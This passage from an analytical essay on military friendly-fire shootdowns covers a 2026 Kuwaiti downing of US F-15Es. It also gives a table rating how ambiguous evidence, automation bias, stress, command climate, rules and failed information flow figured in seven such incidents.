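A former US fighter pilot quoted by NDTV was puzzled by the mistake, because an F-15E is hard to confuse with an Iranian aircraft and allied pilots are trained to query a transponder first. His point about appearance matters only if the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to see the jets. It is not known whether the American transponders were on. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before, but that shows only that stress was possible.

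No final report seems to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but gives no cause. Valduga wrote in late September that the misidentification was still not fully explained.

### The cases side by side

In the table below, "established" means the record shows the factor was present and gives good reason to think it mattered. "Disputed" means the evidence or accounts conflict, "unknown" means too little is public to judge, and "contradicted" means the record counts against the factor. Aggressive command includes a climate that favored quick firing. The last column covers cases in which identifying information, or a correct reading, did not reach the person who fired, which is not one of the five explanations.

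The entries are judgments, and some rest on a single inquiry. Automation bias on the Gettysburg is rated "established" based on the Navy's account, and the Tornado's entries on command and rules come from the RAF Board.

The last column has the most "established" entries, but it is also the easiest to fill. In any large force, some useful fact fails to reach someone every day, and investigators look for such failures after a shootdown. The column would be more convincing if anyone had counted how often the same failures occurred without anyone firing.

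| Case | Ambiguous evidence | Automation bias | Combat stress | Aggressive command | Permissive rules | Information not passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Disputed | Contradicted | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Established |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Disputed | Contradicted | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Established |
| Tornado, 2003 | Disputed | Disputed | Unknown | Established | Established | Established |
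| F/A-18, 2003 | Disputed | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Established |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Disputed | Established | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Established |
| Kuwait F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
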